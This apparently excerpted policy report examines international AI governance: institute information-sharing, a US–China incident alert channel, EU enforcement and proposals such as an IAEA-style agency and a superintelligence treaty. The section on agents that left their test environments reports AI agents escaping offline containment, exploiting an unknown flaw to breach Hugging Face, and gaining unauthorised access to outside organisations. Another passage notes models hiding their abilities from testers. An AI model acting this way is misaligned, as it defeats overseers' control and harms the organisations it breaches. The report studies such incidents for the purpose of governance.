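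Sharing can also benefit companies by sparing them repeated tests. Anthropic's memorandum with Australia already provides for joint evaluations with institutes in three other countries, so at least one developer accepts the principle. A fixed list of recipients is easier for a company to accept than a promise to share "as appropriate", because its lawyers can see exactly who will read what.

### Members that receive more than they give

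A strict rule of equal exchange would exclude members that have neither a frontier developer nor many evaluators, though their companies use the same models and are just as exposed to attack. Adan and colleagues propose tiers of membership instead. Core members would need strong cyber security and have full access to shared material, while associate members would see selected material and join working groups.

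Institutes needn't all contribute in the same way. A small institute could test models in languages that the larger ones can't cover, report incidents in its own country's hospitals or banks, or send an evaluator to work abroad for a year. Free-riding also does less harm here than in defence spending, because a warning isn't used up when another country reads it. If that country then secures its networks, criminals have fewer machines from which to attack everyone else. The main drawbacks for the sender are the staff time and the risk of a leak, and it can reasonably ask a recipient to reduce that risk before sharing anything sensitive.

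### Dependence on two institutes

The Network relies heavily on Britain and the United States for knowledge of unreleased models. In 2025, Thurnherr considered both countries well placed because frontier companies operated there. The dispute over British testing suggests that only the American government can count on early access to American models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, wrote that a UK strategy that relied on its AI institute beyond the next two years was "unserious". The October agreement came later, but it doesn't remove the reason for his view, which is that Washington increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset.

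Relying on one source also spreads its mistakes. If one government's test result came from a bad prompt and nine others accept it, all ten will be wrong. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" and argues that several institutes should examine some of the same questions. At least one other institute should repeat the test for any finding that would prompt emergency measures, even though this takes some of the time before release.

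One remedy is for more countries to be able to test models themselves. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister offered the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and that the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services. The offer could help other institutes train evaluators and interpret results, but it can't give them access to an American company's unreleased model.

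*Safer together* suggests that institutes specialise, with one concentrating on cyberattacks, for example, and another on incidents. It also acknowledges that partners who relied on each other for critical work would suffer if a political dispute ended the cooperation. A safer arrangement would assign each important subject to two institutes in different countries, preferably each with its own agreements with the developers.

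Compulsory access would reduce the dependence further. After the Mythos 5.1 report, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory independent testing. The EU has come closest to requiring it. The Commission's new power to evaluate models could make the AI Office a third major source of findings for the Network, but it is less useful for early warning because a company can release a model elsewhere first. The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks and after Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1.

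## Agreements between rival governments and the bodies that might run them

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. They don't test each other's unreleased models or share what their institutes find. Exchanging warnings takes much less trust, because neither country has to open a data centre or limit what it builds.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

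Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but didn't formally set one up (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

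Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue and a communication channel during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "super intelligence". Each announcement has only one sentence about the channel.

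Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In November, Bessent said the channel would carry prompt notices about serious incidents involving either country's models, and that the two governments would exchange good practice on testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that Bessent gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert.

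Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

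The two governments have not yet published a definition of a serious incident or a deadline for reporting one. A broad definition would send officials too many minor reports, while a narrow one would leave out near misses, which are often the best warning of a worse accident. The 72 hours that some draft laws allow would be far too long for an attack that spreads in minutes.

They also have not named anyone to answer the call. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. A new line could fail in the same way if the person who answers has no authority to speak.

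Finally, neither government has a way to check a warning, or to know whether silence means nothing has happened. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel could still work, because the two countries only need to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, was less sure that they would use it. The plan doesn't involve companies, as he pointed out, and a government can't pass on a warning that its own developers haven't given it.

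### The agents that left their test environments

Two cases from summer 2026 show what such a warning might need to contain. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from test environments meant to keep them offline, then used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform for publishing open-weight models (Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Lim and Kok describe the attackers as an autonomous swarm of 700 agents. In the other case, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

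At first, the victim of such an attack can't tell whether the intruder is a criminal, a foreign intelligence agency or an escaped AI agent. The table suggests what three governments would need to know and when, counting from the developer's discovery of the escape.

| Time | Developer's government | Victim's government | Rival government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hours | Whether the agents are still running and who can stop them | Which systems are under attack | That the developer has lost control of its agents, and whom to call |
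| First day | What the agents reached, and whether they copied themselves or stole passwords | What they took or changed | Internet addresses and other traces to look for in its own networks |
| First week | How they escaped, and whether other developers have the same weakness | Whether the victim's customers are at risk | Whether its own developers could have a similar accident |
| Later | A full report and proof of repairs | Evidence for any legal claim | Enough detail to confirm the first account |

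The traces would be the easiest part for a rival to trust, because its own experts could search for them. The rival would have much more trouble checking that the attack was an accident. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, Chinese analysts would have seen an intruder with American tools exploiting an unknown flaw, which is also what an American intelligence operation might look like.

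An early warning would help the analysts tell an accident from a deliberate intrusion. Suppose they think that nine in ten such intrusions are deliberate, so the odds of an accident are 1:9. A government would rarely reveal its own secret operation before anyone noticed it, so they might judge an early warning 20 times more likely after an accident than after a deliberate intrusion. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20:9, a 69% probability of an accident. If the Americans called only after China had accused them, they would probably claim an accident whether or not it was one, so the estimate would stay near 10%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a deadline for warnings matters.

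A warning can also help an attacker. If American officials described the flaw before the product's maker had fixed it, Chinese hackers could exploit it. The officials could send the traces immediately and withhold the description of the flaw until a fix was ready.

### The European Union's response

The European Union has handled the two cases through its regulator. In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Euronews first reported the requests in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

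Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to this kind of testing. Some argue that it falls under an exemption for research, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If they are right, the EU's authority over a model is weakest during testing, when the developer knows the least about it.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the AI Office could open formal proceedings that month, though Faisal adds that the decision might be delayed until January. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An investigation that begins five months after an escape can establish what went wrong and lead to a penalty for the company, but another government would have needed the first facts within hours.

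### Two declarations without the two leading powers

Governments outside the US–China talks have tried to agree on broader principles. Finland and Norway led a call in September 2026 that had 22 signatories when Finland's president published it. They were leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed.

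The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN members to consider creating an international body that could write common standards, make it possible to check compliance, and convene governments when a model's abilities pass certain thresholds.

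The call doesn't define the thresholds, set a date for negotiations, or include a penalty for companies that refuse testing. The word "mandatory" will have little force until governments write it into law. Still, convening states when a model reaches a threshold is a useful idea, because governments would know in advance what should prompt them to meet. It would work only if somebody could test the model and was willing to announce an unwelcome result.

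The Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, also includes companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI. Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

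The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is the most relevant to the July escape, which happened during testing. But it covers only operations within the developer's control, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that had copied itself to someone else's computers.

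The promises on warnings are weaker. The declaration describes rapid alert systems as essential, but the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The promises do include "precursor signals of serious harm", which could cover near misses. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that it "lacks teeth". A company could find that its model was extremely dangerous, publish the test results and still release the model without breaking any limit in the declaration. The signatories did agree on what they should report, and a later treaty could make that reporting mandatory.

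### An agency on the nuclear model

Several proposals would create a body with stronger powers. Belfield models one on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked organisation that promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states don't divert it to weapons. The proposed International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether developers follow them and help more countries benefit from AI. Its inspectors would examine companies and data centres, whereas the certification scheme described earlier would assess whole countries.

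The agency would grow in stages. National institutes would first test new models and learn to share results, and governments would then agree on common standards at AI summits. Monitoring could begin by checking whether companies had published the documents they promised. The agency would try remote monitoring and send auditors to data centres only after that. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first rules, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

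A country that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips under the Secure Chips Agreement described earlier. The agency could not impose this penalty, because governments control exports. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes the same division in the nuclear system, where the IAEA inspects and states apply the export controls. An AI agency could therefore find a violation without any government acting on it.

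Belfield answers three common objections. The first is that governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is, whereas they did agree about nuclear weapons in 1957. Belfield expects testing to supply the missing evidence. The second is that AI is only software. Belfield answers that training it requires huge, visible equipment. The third is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that, by most assessments, it has succeeded at building agreement and detecting violations, and that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it.

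### A treaty led by the United States and China

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, want a much stricter arrangement. Their 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is meant to stop anyone from building AI that is far better than humans at every mental task until developers can do so safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

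The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no approval, and people could keep using existing models. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit.

The draft would require any group of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days but take nearly five years to reach 10²⁴. The limit would prevent a small hidden cluster from completing a banned run quickly, though it would still allow many small experiments. The draft would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make monitoring harder.

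The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council and could later admit other countries. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring, and both countries could also use their own intelligence gathering to check for cheating. A violator would face sanctions, visa bans and the loss of chips, and the coalition could disrupt a dangerous project if these penalties failed.

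These responses would have to be very fast. If a state expelled the inspectors from the 71,000-chip site in the earlier examples, it could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten hours and train the example model, which needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in about two weeks. Sanctions usually take much longer to work. The draft would be safer if no country kept so many working chips in a place it fully controlled, but the two powers would find this one of the hardest conditions to accept.

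The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. They also list its drawbacks: the world would give up useful new AI, monitoring could leak secrets, and the United States would lose its technological lead.

### A club of allies

Belfield also describes a US-led partnership in which allied governments and companies would train frontier models together at highly secure sites. Members would begin with a pilot project, increase their investment if it worked, and eventually bring in the remaining private projects. They would share the information the project produced and could exclude a member that misused it.

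Friendly governments could set up this partnership without waiting for China. Belfield argues that it would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one country or by a technology company. But it would mainly monitor its own members, and the most worrying secret project is likely to be outside it. A country outside the partnership might also see a joint project at heavily guarded sites as an attempt to win the race, and respond by speeding up. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the final stage, by which time the two sides may have even less reason to trust each other.

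### A network of expert bodies

Komaitis opposes starting with a global overseer and takes the internet as a model, because no single body runs the whole network. One organisation develops its technical standards, regional registries coordinate its addresses, and another body coordinates its names.

Internet security developed in a similar way. In 1988, a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet, and the response was poorly coordinated. The United States then set up an emergency response centre, but it did not become a world authority. Other countries and companies formed their own teams, and in 1990 some of them created a forum for sharing what they learned.

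Komaitis wants AI institutes to follow this pattern. Each country would build enough expertise to question the claims of companies and foreign governments, and common standards would make their results comparable. An expert in Nairobi might notice a problem with a local language that a tester in California would miss. The institutes would need accreditation, secure ways to exchange information and controlled access to models.

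A network like this has no single headquarters that a powerful state could capture, and it could start with existing institutes. But it has little leverage over developers that refuse to take part. A company that ignores the internet's common standards can't easily connect to everyone else, whereas a developer that refuses an evaluation can still train and sell its model. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, which weakens the comparison.

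| Design | What it monitors | Who sees the data | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency on the nuclear model | Developers and data centres | The agency's auditors | Loss of chips, if exporting countries agree |
| Treaty led by the US and China | Chip clusters, training runs and some research | A technical body and the leading governments | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
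| Club of allies | The members' joint project | The members | Exclusion from the project |
| Network of expert bodies | Models and incidents | National bodies, which share their findings | Publicity and action under national law |

Belfield and Komaitis would both start by strengthening the national institutes, though their end goals differ. Governments can therefore take that step without first deciding whether the world needs a central inspector. The treaty, however, depends on the two strongest powers accepting limits, and better cooperation among the others won't bring that about by itself.

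### What carries over from nuclear inspection

Officials often propose an "IAEA for AI" without specifying which parts of the agency they would copy. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 of the agency's tools and judged how easily each could be applied to AI. The IAEA compares what states declare with what inspectors find and what analysts learn from other sources, which makes a false declaration harder to maintain.

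Krawec considers the IAEA's database of public information the easiest tool to copy. It collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries they cover. An independent group could build a similar one for AI without permission. Voluntary reporting would be moderately feasible, because developers already publish some information about their models. A compulsory list of each data centre's hardware would be much harder, because no international body can demand one.

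Such a list would allow inspectors to use material accounting, the core of the nuclear system:

missing stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a data centre starts the year with 71,000 chips, receives 6,000, sends away 1,500 and has 75,000 at the end, 500 are missing. Chips are in some ways easier to count than nuclear material, because each chip is a separate object with a serial number, while a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid always has some measurement error. Inspectors would still need to see broken chips, because otherwise an operator could explain any gap by claiming that the missing chips had failed.

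Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much missing material would matter. The IAEA assumes that someone might be able to make a bomb from about 8 kilograms of plutonium. AI has no comparable fixed threshold, because the number of chips needed for a given capability keeps falling.

Material accounting, which detects the removal of plutonium by checking whether any is missing from a store, does not work for software. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

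| Nuclear tool | Chips | Models and other software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations | Useful if inspectors can compare them with sales and site records | Useful for released models, but easy to leave things out |
| Material accounting | Works well for registered chips | Fails, because copying leaves no gap |
| Seals and cameras | Show whether someone has moved or opened equipment | Don't show what a running chip is calculating |
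| Routine inspections | Can confirm numbers and wiring | Need experts who can test the model |
| Environmental samples | Heat and power give weaker clues | No equivalent |
| Special inspections | Can look for missing chips | May arrive after someone has moved or deleted the files |

Seals suit nuclear material that can sit untouched in a container for years. A chip is only useful while it is running, so a seal on its cabinet proves little about what the chip is computing. Seals would be more useful on chips that a state had agreed to keep switched off, or on network connections that it had agreed not to change.

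Ansari points out that chips are also harder to detect at a border than nuclear material, because they aren't radioactive. Inspectors can recognise traces of enriched uranium without being able to build a bomb. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that checking an AI model's abilities is different, because the inspector needs to be about as capable as the model. This may be too strict, since an evaluator can often check an answer without being able to produce it. But the problem is serious when a model can hide its abilities from its testers.

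When the numbers don't match, the IAEA normally asks the state for an explanation first. It can then repeat its measurements or request a special inspection with wider access, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains. An AI agency could copy this procedure almost unchanged, which would give a state with poor records a chance to correct them before anyone accused it of cheating.

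The IAEA's history shows that inspections can detect violations but cannot stop them by themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the discovery of Iran's undeclared nuclear work in the early 2000s and of discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. Outside information also mattered in Iran's case, since an Iranian opposition group had publicly exposed the enrichment site at Natanz before inspectors visited it. Although inspectors had detected the discrepancies in North Korea, other governments did not stop the country from later leaving the nuclear treaty and testing a bomb in 2006.

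The IAEA is also a limited model for an agreement between the United States and China. Most of its inspections take place in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The recognised nuclear powers, including both of these countries, accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agreement would have to monitor the two leaders themselves. The American and Russian arms treaties are a better precedent, because each side inspected the other. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes on-site inspections and continuous monitoring as important to those treaties' effectiveness. But the inspectors were counting missiles and warheads, while an AI system's capabilities can change with a software update.

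### Why rivals might accept monitoring, or refuse it

The United States and China may each see a limit on AI as a victory for the other. American officials could object that a pause would give away the US lead, and Chinese officials that it would make that lead permanent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the US and the world". According to Lim and Kok, Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up.

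The draft treaty's researchers reply that neither country can safely slow down alone. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. With verification, each side could slow down without relying on the other's word. This argument is convincing only if both governments fear the technology, or losing the race, more than they value the chance of winning. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that in September Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. China's support for safeguards may be sincere, but the country that is behind also gives up less by slowing down.

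Inspectors could also be spies. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with some knowledge by the Chinese government. China called the accusation groundless. American developers would be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors after that, and China might fear that the Americans would use its data centres' locations to choose targets.

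Supporters of verification reply that inspectors needn't see a computer's contents, because several of the methods described earlier would release only the result of a check. They can add that refusing inspections doesn't stop spying, and that a government without reliable information may plan for the worst. Sceptics can fairly answer that nobody has tested these methods in a large working data centre. The two countries could begin with checks that reveal little, such as counting chips at a few sites each has chosen.

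Military use is harder to regulate because the same chips can train a commercial model one week and plan air strikes the next. An agreement that exempted military sites would let a state move its secret project to one, but generals on both sides would probably refuse an agreement that covered them. Harack and colleagues judge that detailed rules for AI-enabled devices in areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. The pledge to involve humans in military decisions would be hard to verify, because a foreign inspector couldn't tell whether an officer had considered a target carefully or simply pressed a button, and a software update could remove the officer's role altogether.

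Arms control offers a partial solution. Inspectors could count the chips at a military site without learning what the chips were used for, much as they once counted missiles without seeing the war plans. These inspections would limit the size of a military project but not its purpose.

Countries without frontier developers object that they could have to register their chips and open their data centres to protect a system that mainly benefits others. Belfield's agency would address this by sharing research and access to AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology, and the Finland–Norway call warns against widening the gap in access. Such promises would be more persuasive if they were funded. Belfield mentions a French proposal for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest.

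Finally, a body strong enough to stop dangerous projects could also stop harmless ones. Under the draft treaty, two governments would initially decide which AI systems everyone else could train and which research was too dangerous. They might use that power to protect their own companies or to watch their critics. The researchers admit their plan creates some paths to authoritarian rule. They consider it riskier to continue as we are, because a few companies or governments could end up controlling far more powerful AI.

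Komaitis would avoid this danger by spreading expertise among many institutions. The treaty's supporters can reply that a network that can't stop anyone offers little protection if a developer is about to cause a disaster. A compromise could let many countries examine the evidence but leave enforcement to a small council, whose emergency orders would expire unless a larger group renewed them. The United States and China might refuse to let other countries overrule them, but without that power, other countries would have little reason to join.
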